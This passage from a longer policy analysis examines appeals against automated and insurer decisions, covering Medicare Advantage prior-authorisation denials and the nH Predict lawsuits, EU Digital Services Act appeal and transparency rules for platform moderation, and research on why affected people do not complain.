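From the third level on, Ruth has to pursue the case herself, and the hearing and the court each require a minimum sum in dispute.

A faster procedure applies when the insurer approves a stay and then stops covering it. Ruth must receive a notice at least two days before the coverage stops, and she has until noon on the day before it stops to appeal to an outside body of medical reviewers. The insurer doesn't have to send her a detailed explanation of why it thinks she no longer qualifies until she appeals. So she has to decide whether to appeal before she learns the full reasons, possibly within a day, while recovering from surgery. If she stays and loses the appeal, she pays for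 the extra days.

### Nearly 53 million requests

Insurers must report their decisions to CMS, and the health policy research organisation KFF analyses the data. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the latest complete year. Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests that year and refused 4.1 million (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those they appealed. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

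The overturn rate ranged from 51.0 percent at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, to 95.5 percent at Centene. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance refused 4.2 percent, but UnitedHealth required approval much less often (1.0 request per member, compared with 3.0 at Elevance).

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 the six largest insurers refused 12 percent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 percent of the refusals that patients appealed. These figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF had to weight them by membership because insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals. They therefore do not show that appeals have become less successful.

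Appeals succeed even more often in cases like Ruth's. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's independent watchdog, covers requests made in June 2024 to enter a skilled nursing facility. The 19 insurers in the review refused 12 percent of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. Among appealed refusals by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests, 97 percent were reversed.

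Insurers attribute reversals mainly to missing paperwork. Ruth's hospital, for example, might send the request without the physical therapist's notes, and the insurer refuses it. Her doctor attaches the notes to the appeal, and the insurer approves it. Both decisions were reasonable given the documents the insurer had. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP, the insurers' association, made this argument about the June report, and KFF accepts it as a possible reason for the high overturn rate. Even then, the patient loses time. Initial refusals delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

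KFF also suggests an explanation less flattering to insurers. Upholding a refusal that the independent reviewer then overturns hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant them all. Becker's reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of appealed refusals of skilled nursing care. Missing documents would explain that figure only if they were missing in almost every case and, once supplied, almost always supported the patient. A policy of granting appeals explains it more easily, and so does a large number of bad refusals.

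### How many refusals are wrong

The overturn rate covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it doesn't show that four in five of all refusals are wrong. If we assume for now that every reversal means the refusal was an error and every upheld refusal was right, KFF's rates for 2024 put the share of wrong refusals anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. At those rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win 93. We don't know how many of the other 885 are wrong. If none are, the total is 93 in 1,000. If all are, it is 93 + 885 = 978 in 1,000.

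In general, let a be the appeal rate, r the overturn rate and w the unknown share of wrong decisions among the refusals that nobody appealed. The share of wrong refusals is then

a × r + (1 − a) × w

and since w can be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between a × r and a × r + (1 − a). The distance between the two limits is 1 − a, so it depends only on how many people appeal. An overturn rate of 99 percent would not narrow the range at all. The table applies the formula to KFF's figures for all services and to the inspector general's for care after a hospital stay.

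| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

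Patients won 95 percent of appeals over skilled nursing and 36 percent of appeals over long-term care hospitals. The lower limits are still only about four points apart, because patients appealed twice as large a share of the long-term care hospital refusals.

The people who appeal are also not a random group. Doctors presumably put more effort into cases they expect to win, which would make w lower than the overturn rate. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or never learn that they can. The appeals data don't show which effect is larger.

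A random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would give an estimate of w, the share of them that were wrong. Suppose independent physicians examine 200 of these refusals and find 20 wrong. The estimate for w is then 10 percent, with a margin of error of about four points. The share of wrong refusals overall is 9.3 + 0.885 × 10, or about 18 percent, and probably between 14 and 22 percent. The sample would narrow the range for the overall share from 88 points to about eight. The reviewers would have to get the full medical records from the patients' doctors, because the insurer's file may lack the document that would have justified the care.

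They should also check some of the 93 reversals. If half of these happened only because a doctor sent missing notes, the lower limit falls from 9.3 to about 4.7 percent. Some of the 22 upheld refusals may be wrong too.

### What a random sample found

An earlier, similar study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), sampled from all the refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. Investigators drew 250 refused authorisations and 250 refused payments at random, then dropped 70 cases that did not fit the study. Specialists in Medicare's rules reviewed the remaining 430. Where medical need was in question, a physician read the records, and a panel of three had to agree before the investigators counted the service as necessary.

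They estimated that 13 percent of the refused authorisations met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have covered the care. That came to 1,631 refusals in one week, or about 85,000 in a year at the same pace. The final sample had only 247 authorisation cases, so the true share could easily be a few points higher or lower.

AHIP objected that the press had made too much of this. According to ThinkAdvisor (2022), it pointed out that the investigators had faulted only 33 of the 247 refusals (13 percent) and that insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. This is a reasonable point about scale, since 13 percent of 5 percent is less than 1 percent of all requests, but that share still amounts to 85,000 refusals.

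The review also found several cases in which the insurer had asked for documents it did not need or already had. One insurer refused a Botox injection for incontinence, saying it lacked records of earlier treatment that the doctor had sent with the request. But the figures also lend the insurers some support. In only 3 percent of the refusals in the sample had the request met Medicare's rules and the insurer reversed its decision within three months, mostly after an appeal. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that insurers reversed at least 6 percent of all refusals on appeal. The comparison is rough, because 3 percent of the sample is about seven cases and some appeals take longer than three months. Still, it suggests that a fair number of reversals followed refusals that the inspector general's reviewers would have accepted.

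So 13 percent of the refused requests met the rules, and about 10 percent met them and were still refused three months later. Every appeal of a wrongly refused request in the sample succeeded, but most of these requests were never appealed.

### What the lawsuits allege and what is established

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's summary of the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped because of the algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota on behalf of everyone in the same position.

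The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has an "error rate" of 90 percent comes from the complaint. The figure is the alleged share of challenged refusals that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients challenged a refusal. By the formula above, the share of wrong refusals could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, a range too wide to show how often refusals were wrong. The 0.2 percent figure is also doubtful for this kind of care, since the inspector general found that patients appealed 18 percent of refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities.

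The court has not yet decided whether the software replaced the physicians. In 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these matters. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so members could sue over whether the company had kept its word. Their remaining way to challenge the system as a whole depends on what the company told them about its procedure, in a general statement that few can have read closely.

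The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI review board supervised it. UnitedHealth may withhold the data, the rules and the source code. The plaintiffs will therefore learn a good deal about the company's intentions but will not be able to run Lokken's case through the tool.

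The same order mentions a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is well established, but the insurer changed its reviewer and its software together, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. Other evidence suggests that the reviewer mattered at least as much as the software. The court accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. According to Becker's, naviHealth refused 68 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 percent for long-term care hospitals in June 2024, compared with 14 percent for skilled nursing, where it does use the tool. Rehabilitation hospitals are more expensive and have stricter conditions, so the software may still have contributed to refusals,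 but these numbers show that a company can refuse most requests without it. The 97 percent overturn rate for naviHealth's refusals doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, because it covers admissions, while the complaint is largely about how long a stay should last.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue as a class, and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

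Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar case in Kentucky, also over nH Predict. In August 2025 a judge allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract to proceed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The claims rest partly on the allegation that Humana never told members it was using AI to make coverage decisions. This case was also still undecided in July 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Status Report* (2026).

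Humana argues in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that a class action cannot work here, because only a study of each patient's records and predictions could show who was harmed. This is partly right, since a prediction of 16 days did not harm a patient who recovered in 14. But whether staff had to keep to the predictions is the same question for every patient, and an individual appeal won't settle it, because the reviewer decides only whether that patient needs care.

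### Whether a reversal changes the next decision

Insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. If they had used those reversals to correct their criteria, they should now be refusing fewer of the requests that win on appeal. The steady rate suggests that most insurers reverse individual refusals without changing their criteria, although the totals may hide changes in the mix of patients and services.

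The inspector general's 2022 review describes two payment cases in which a single error led to a correction. One insurer refused to pay for an approved radiation treatment because its software misread the dates. The provider disputed the refusal with a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and updated the system. Another insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and so treated her as outside its network. The insurer noticed this only because the investigators asked for the file, and then found that the error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

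Many of the wrong refusals in the review arose because insurers applied conditions that traditional Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan. Some patients won their MRI on appeal, but the condition stayed in place for everyone else. The inspector general asked CMS to clarify which conditions insurers may add. CMS made a broader correction with a rule that took effect in 2023 and applies to coverage from 2024. It requires insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria and lets them use their own only where Medicare's are incomplete.

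The same rule requires insurers to judge medical need from the individual patient's circumstances, including her history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS explained in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end her coverage on the prediction alone. It must first reassess her condition and give specific reasons why she no longer qualifies. This would outlaw the practice the lawsuits describe. But it does not entitle Ruth to learn that an algorithm made a prediction about her, so she would struggle to report a breach.

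Since January 2026 insurers must also give the requesting doctor a specific reason for each refusal, and answer non-urgent requests within 7 days instead of 14. A doctor who learns that the therapist's notes are missing can send them with a new request instead of appealing. If missing documents do cause most reversals, both the number of appeals and the share that succeed should fall from 2026 on.

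People outside the insurers can't compare how often refusals that involved an algorithm are overturned with how often other refusals are, because insurers don't have to report how many refusals involved one. Since March 2026, each insurer has had to post its approval and refusal rates and the share of requests approved after an appeal. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, what the appeals were about, or why they reversed a refusal. CMS has proposed requiring the number of appeals, and expects to require data by type of service from 2027. A bill in Congress would also make insurers report how many refusals involved technology such as AI.

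In June the inspector general recommended that CMS address whatever in the initial reviews is causing so many skilled nursing denials to be overturned. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

### WISeR: AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare

On January 1, 2026, CMS introduced AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some pain treatments. Technology companies use AI to help review requests, and a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal.

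CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. This gives the traditional programme an incentive like the one in Medicare Advantage, but more direct, because an insurer that refuses necessary care may at least have to pay for the complications later. CMS can reduce a company's payment for poor performance, which should discourage careless refusals if the agency checks enough of them.

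Patients also contest these refusals differently. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it as often as necessary, but the patient can appeal only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. Few doctors will implant a nerve stimulator after Medicare has refused the request. The older prior authorisation schemes in traditional Medicare already produce few appeals. In 2022, reviewers refused 27.6 percent of requests. Patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of those refusals and won 28.7 percent of the appeals. Depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong, the overall share of wrong refusals could be anywhere between 1.8 and 95.4 percent. KFF found no comparable appeals data for 2023 or 2024.

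The first full year of WISeR ends on December 31, so CMS cannot yet have complete results. WISeR's refusal rate will mean little unless someone checks whether the refused treatments were necessary. CMS could have independent physicians review a random sample of each company's refusals, including those that no doctor resubmitted.

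## Online platforms: reasons, appeals and error data under the Digital Services Act

American health insurers don't have to report how many of their refusals involved an algorithm, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms in the European Union to disclose whether they used software each time they take down a post. They must disclose this both to the person who posted and in a public database. The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It also gives users a right to appeal and requires platforms to publish estimates of how often their software is wrong.

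### How software takes down a post

Platforms use two main kinds of automated moderation. Matching software compares each new post with images, videos or texts that moderators have already judged to break the rules, and acts on the copies. Classifiers are models trained on posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and they estimate how likely a new post is to break a particular rule.

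Suppose Tomáš, a Czech blacksmith, posts a photo of a kitchen knife he has made. The platform bans the sale of weapons but allows kitchen knives. Its classifier scores the photo 0.93 for weapon sales. The platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.90, sends those between 0.60 and 0.90 to a moderator and leaves the rest alone, so it removes the photo within seconds. A platform can also show a post to fewer people, cover it with a warning or stop it from earning money, and Tomáš could lose his account after repeated removals.

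The classifier can make this mistake even when it works as intended. If its scores are accurate, between 5 and 10 percent of the posts that score from 0.90 to 0.95 break no rule. Among a million such posts, that means 50,000 to 100,000 wrong removals. The platform could avoid these removals by raising the threshold to 0.95, but then at least 900,000 posts that do break the rules would stay up until a moderator reviewed them.

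### What the platform owes the user

Under Article 17 of the DSA, the platform must send Tomáš a statement of reasons by the day it removes his photo. The statement must give the facts and the rule the platform relied on, explain why the photo breaks that rule, and tell him whether software found the photo or helped make the decision. Platforms must send the same kind of statement when they demote a post, stop payments or suspend an account, though not for bulk commercial spam. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision should contain, calls the statement the most developed existing record of its kind.

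Tomáš would be entitled to the statement even if a human moderator had removed the photo, whereas the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The DSA text published by the Council of the EU also requires the information to be precise enough to let the user "effectively exercise the possibilities for redress". EU judges had to work out a similar link between explanation and redress for the GDPR in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

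Article 20 then gives Tomáš at least six months to object, free of charge, through the platform's own system. The DSA calls this a complaint, but it works as an appeal because the platform must reverse its decision if he shows that the photo was allowed. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right.

Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, this wording lets staff supervise from a higher level without examining every complaint. That reading fits the text, since "supervision" does not usually mean deciding each case oneself. But it would also let software reject Tomáš's complaint while an employee checks a sample of rejections, and he would not know whether his was in the sample.

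Article 21 lets Tomáš take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to rule. The platform pays the body's fees, and Tomáš pays nothing or a nominal amount, even if he loses, unless he acted in bad faith. He can still go to court. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling.

### What researchers and regulators get

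Platforms also have duties that help people who study or supervise them. Article 24 requires each platform to send its statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Article 15 requires it to publish, at least once a year, the number of complaints it received, the number of decisions it reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools.

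These duties would do little for Tomáš. He can see that his photo shows a kitchen knife, but he knows of only one decision. A researcher can count every removal under the weapons rule but cannot look at the posts, because the database records neither the content nor its author. If removals tripled in one week, she could not tell whether the classifier had become worse or more people had tried to sell weapons.

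*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements of reasons from the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the DSA began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. None of the other appeal systems described so far has corrected nearly as many decisions.

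Users still appeal only a small share of decisions, at most about a tenth and probably far less. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the same eight platforms for just eight months of 2024, while all platforms together have received 165 million appeals since the start.

The published error rates are harder to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported that it removed about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025 with an accuracy of 99.2 percent, which implies about 220,000 mistakes. The DSA does not prescribe how to measure accuracy. If a company counts only the removals it later reversed, its published error rate is a lower limit on the true rate, like the one for Medicare Advantage.

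### How good the database is

*Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical analysis, described a public record of each decision as revolutionary because earlier reports had given only totals for periods of six months or more. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), the first large study, covered 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days. It found that all eight platforms met the formal requirements, but most left out optional details that would have made the entries useful. The database also had no explicit way to record a decision against an account rather than a single post.

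Tessa and Shahi's team compared platforms' statements of reasons from before and after the European Parliament elections of June 2024, for which platforms had promised extra measures against manipulation, and found no meaningful change. The researchers could not determine whether the platforms had done little or the database could not show what they had done. They also found that the early problems with the data had persisted for a year.

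It is especially hard to find out how many decisions software makes. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram declared extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated actions in the database. The two sets of figures may use different definitions of automation. If a moderator judged an image and software then removed a thousand copies, a company could count those removals as automated or not. But both sets come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and anyone who wants to know the share of automated decisions has to choose between them.

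The Commission introduced standard templates for the reports in July 2025, partly to allow such comparisons. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports in the new format and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants. Google, which owns YouTube, blamed a lack of official guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figure was for signed-in users. Readers can doubt this figure just by comparing it with the population, but an error rate that was wrong by the same factor would look plausible.

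The reasons are often formulaic. Earlier studies reviewed by Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms favoured broad categories and cited a breach of their terms of service without naming the exact provision. If the message Tomáš receives is equally vague, he learns only that his photo broke the rules on "restricted goods" and has to guess that the software took his knife for a weapon. Platforms could send a standard sentence that names the exact rule and the feature that triggered it, even if nobody could write 3.4 million individual explanations a day. Researchers cited by Tessa and colleagues have already used language models to match statements with the relevant clauses of a platform's terms.

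### What the outside bodies decide

By mid-2026, nine bodies in eight member states were certified. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its scope. It made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average.

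In 7,378 of these decisions (72 percent), the platform had not sent the disputed content. The centre then usually decides for the user by default. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of 2,907 cases, or 59 percent. Counting the default decisions as wins for users would raise that figure to 88 percent, but most of those wins would reflect missing content rather than a finding that the platform had moderated wrongly.

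The 59 percent figure combines two opposite kinds of mistake. The centre overturned 52 percent of decisions to remove a post and 63 percent of decisions to leave up a reported post. Organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted many of the cases about posts left up, and presumably chose clear examples. The platforms also decide which files to send, so the reviewed cases may differ from the rest.

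Missing files matter most for people who have lost an account. The centre received more than 5,000 in-scope disputes over suspensions but could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35 percent of those, its lowest rate. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes say that they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, even when the user has provided the agreed details. If so, they may be unable to review the suspension properly themselves.

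Some obstacles were legal or technical and could be removed. According to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, YouTube at first said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending the centre content.

### How often platforms follow the rulings

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives the most detailed figures. They come from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin that Eder and Russo work for. The platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights had recommended in 64.9 percent of cases overall, with a rate close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta.

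These rates include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Users got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta. User Rights has an interest in showing that the system works, which makes its poor figures for Meta more credible.

An earlier figure for Meta looks better, but it covers only the Appeals Centre Europe rulings to which Meta had responded. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had implemented about half of these, or around 100. In its 2026 report, the centre describes more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three anti-hate organisations and says it knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented.

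Many disputes end before a ruling. User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider, and in 35.8 percent of completed cases the platform changed its decision at that point. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. In these cases, a person at the platform may have looked at the case properly for the first time.

### From a successful appeal to the software

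If a moderator restores Tomáš's photo, the platform can add it to the classifier's training data with the label "allowed", so that the next version learns from it. It can also adjust the threshold, for instance if many of the removals it reverses under the weapons rule scored just above 0.90. If the photo is on a matching list, the platform can take it off, so that copies other people post later are no longer matched.

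Meta and YouTube say that their moderators' decisions help to train their models, but they publish little about what happens to reversals. The DSA requires them to report how many decisions they reversed, but not what they changed as a result. Appeals can also skew the training data, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

The best public evidence comes from the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review selected decisions on its platforms. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a post in which a user in Brazil showed symptoms of breast cancer, some of them on uncovered breasts. Instagram's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, but the software failed to recognise the Portuguese words for breast cancer in the image. Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case.

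After one appeal, the Board recommended in January 2021 that Meta improve how its software reads text in images. Meta introduced an additional classifier for health content that July. According to Meta's figures, which the Board later published, the change sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers over 30 days in early 2023 that the software would previously have removed. The figure does not show how many of those posts the reviewers then allowed, and outsiders cannot check it.

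Meta missed such a signal in another of the Board's cases. A moderator had wrongly put a cartoon about police violence in Colombia on one of Meta's matching lists, and the software then removed copies of it, including one that had been online for 16 months. According to the Board's decision of September 2022, 215 people appealed and 98 percent of them won. Meta took the cartoon off the list only after the case reached the Board. Until then, reviewers had restored posts one at a time, much as the Australian tribunal cancelled Robodebt bills one at a time. The Board recommended that Meta reassess any listed item that people often appeal successfully.

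Meta publishes a table twice a year showing its commitment and progress on each of the Board's recommendations. This is more than most organisations in the earlier cases disclosed about their corrections, but it is the company's own account.

The outside bodies could become a second source of corrections. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use trends in the rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems, but they name no platform that has done so. Appeals Centre Europe rules only on individual posts and makes no general observations in its decisions, so others have to look for patterns across them. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, submits posts in Slovak that it considers hate speech. The centre agreed with digiQ in 84 percent of the cases it could review, mostly posts that the platforms' automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed.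 The high rate could be due to software that handles Slovak badly, careful selection by digiQ, or both. In March 2026 the centre sent examples from digiQ and two similar organisations to the Commission and the national regulators for their report on systemic risks.

### Few disputes, high costs and abuse

Critics can fairly ask whether the outside bodies handle enough disputes to matter. Users file an average of more than 80 million appeals a year within the platforms, and Appeals Centre Europe receives about one dispute for every 3,400 of them. User Rights also declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of those because the dispute was outside the scope of Article 21.

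The bodies reply that users don't know about them. Platforms have to mention these bodies in the statement of reasons, but Appeals Centre Europe reports no progress on this. TikTok told a network of such bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its information by the end of the year, and did not answer when the network asked again in December. The number of eligible disputes the centre receives each month rose ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, which suggests unmet demand.

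Cost is a more serious objection to reviewing every internal appeal by hand. At two minutes each, 165 million appeals would take 5.5 million hours, or roughly 1,700 people working full-time for two years. Companies of this size could probably afford that, though two minutes is not much time for a difficult case in a small language. Fees for disputes taken to outside bodies would add to the cost. These bodies may not charge more than their costs or tie their members' pay to who wins, which limits their incentive to favour users in order to attract more cases.

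Because appeals are free, people can also flood the system with them. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who often sends manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider the share of complaints that are unfounded as well as the number. The share matters for organisations that file many disputes, such as Vigilia Tech, which submitted hundreds in March 2026 about racist comments on Instagram around a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and decided all 20 against Meta.

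### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal posts to the largest platforms from April 2024 to July 2025 and then tried the internal and outside appeal routes. HateAid (2025) found "serious deficiencies". In November 2025 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, began to investigate whether X informs people of the outcome of their reports and their right to appeal, and whether its complaint system is easy to use.

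The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that users of Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. Article 20 requires a system that helps people submit precise and well-supported complaints, so this was a basic fault, visible to anyone who opened the form. Reviewers had only the post that the software had already judged.

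The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the DSA, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). In Meta's case, it accepted commitments instead. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced on 30 November 2026 that these were legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will be able to report illegal content within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 previously needed, and that appeals will have a text box and room for up to three files. If Tomáš had posted his photo on Instagram, he could then explain in his appeal that it shows a kitchen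 knife.

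## Who complains and who does not

Users of online platforms file tens of millions of appeals a year, while New York City received two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Platform users probably complain more because they can see that a post is gone, know who removed it and can object on the same screen, while a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. How often the software is wrong probably has little to do with the difference.

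### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) is the best-known account of what happens before anyone objects. A person first has to recognise an experience as harmful (naming). She then has to hold someone else responsible and believe that something can be done (blaming). Finally, she has to tell those she holds responsible and ask for a remedy (claiming). If they refuse, or delay so long that she takes the delay for a refusal, there is a dispute.

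Their main example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For years these workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem.

People drop out at each of these stages after an automated decision. A job applicant may never name the harm, because employers reject most applicants anyway. Marta, the electrician, knows that the refused loan hurts her but may blame her own finances. Samir, the suspended driver, blames Uber but cannot find anyone to bring his claim to.

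People drop out at each stage before an objection, and these losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same wrong decision. If half of them suspect that something is wrong, half of those blame the organisation, and a quarter of those object, only about 60 people object. Felstiner and colleagues report that most people drop out early, so an organisation that studies only the objections it receives will miss most of this loss.

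They also warn that reforms to help people at the last stage, such as small claims courts, may increase inequality. Suppose 1,000 well-off people and 1,000 poor people receive wrong refusals, and 400 of the first group but only 100 of the second realise it. If a quarter of those who realise it object, 100 well-off people and 25 poor people do so. A simpler form that doubles the share who object raises those numbers to 200 and 50, widening the gap from 75 to 150. A reform only for poorer people, such as a fee waiver, would narrow the gap but could not help the 900 poor people who never noticed the error. The three scholars suspected this effect but did not measure it.

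The account is hard to test. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that the three stages are difficult to tell apart, and that surveys cannot record many of the injuries people fail to notice. Automated decisions are easier to study in this respect, because the organisation usually has a record of everyone it refused. It could compare the age, region or language of the people who appealed with those of the people who did not. If independent reviewers also checked a random sample of refusals in each group, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage, the organisation would learn which groups most often left wrong decisions unchallenged.

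### Who stays silent

Ombudsmen's headline figures are a poor guide to who does not complain. The Irish Ombudsman's *Ombudsman receives highest number of public service complaints in over 30 years* (2026) reports 5,297 complaints in 2025, or roughly one for every 1,000 residents. It breaks them down by public body, with 1,793 about local authorities and 686 about the Department of Social Protection. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Fairness under pressure* (2025) reports that more than 17,500 people turned to the Ombudsperson in the Canadian province of British Columbia in 2024/25. Neither set of figures includes the income, education, age or language of the people who complained.

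People in serious trouble sometimes reach an ombudsman. The authorities had wrongly refused accessible transport to one man in British Columbia whose disability made him automatically eligible. A woman had no money for food because an office had withheld her assistance cheque. Such cases show that vulnerable people can use an ombudsman, but they do not show how many others in the same position accepted the refusal.

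The number of people who don't complain is easier to measure when an organisation knows everyone it has harmed. Australia's employment department asked 361 job seekers for evidence about their unlawfully cancelled payments, and only 15 percent sent any. The low response suggests that telling people they may claim isn't enough to get them to do so.

Research on public administration divides the effort of dealing with a government office into three kinds of cost, and *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) applies this division to AI. Learning costs come from working out the rules and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs include forms, deadlines and documents, such as the old payslips Daniel needed to dispute his Robodebt bill. Psychological costs come from the strain of repeated contact, as when Mr D had to explain the same tribunal decision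 to one official after another.

These burdens affect how many people come forward. Reports rose by 33 percent when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. Fees, compulsory appointments and similar obstacles deter poorer people and those with weak digital skills more than others. Most of this evidence concerns applications for services, but an appeal needs much the same paperwork and often comes at a worse time, after someone has lost an income.

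Fear probably adds to the psychological burden of complaining when the person still depends on the organisation. A driver may want to keep the rest of his account in good standing, and a visa holder may not want to annoy the department that will decide her next application. Mr D had reason to worry about this, because the department told him not to keep complaining about the matter.

### An experiment that separated explanation from contest

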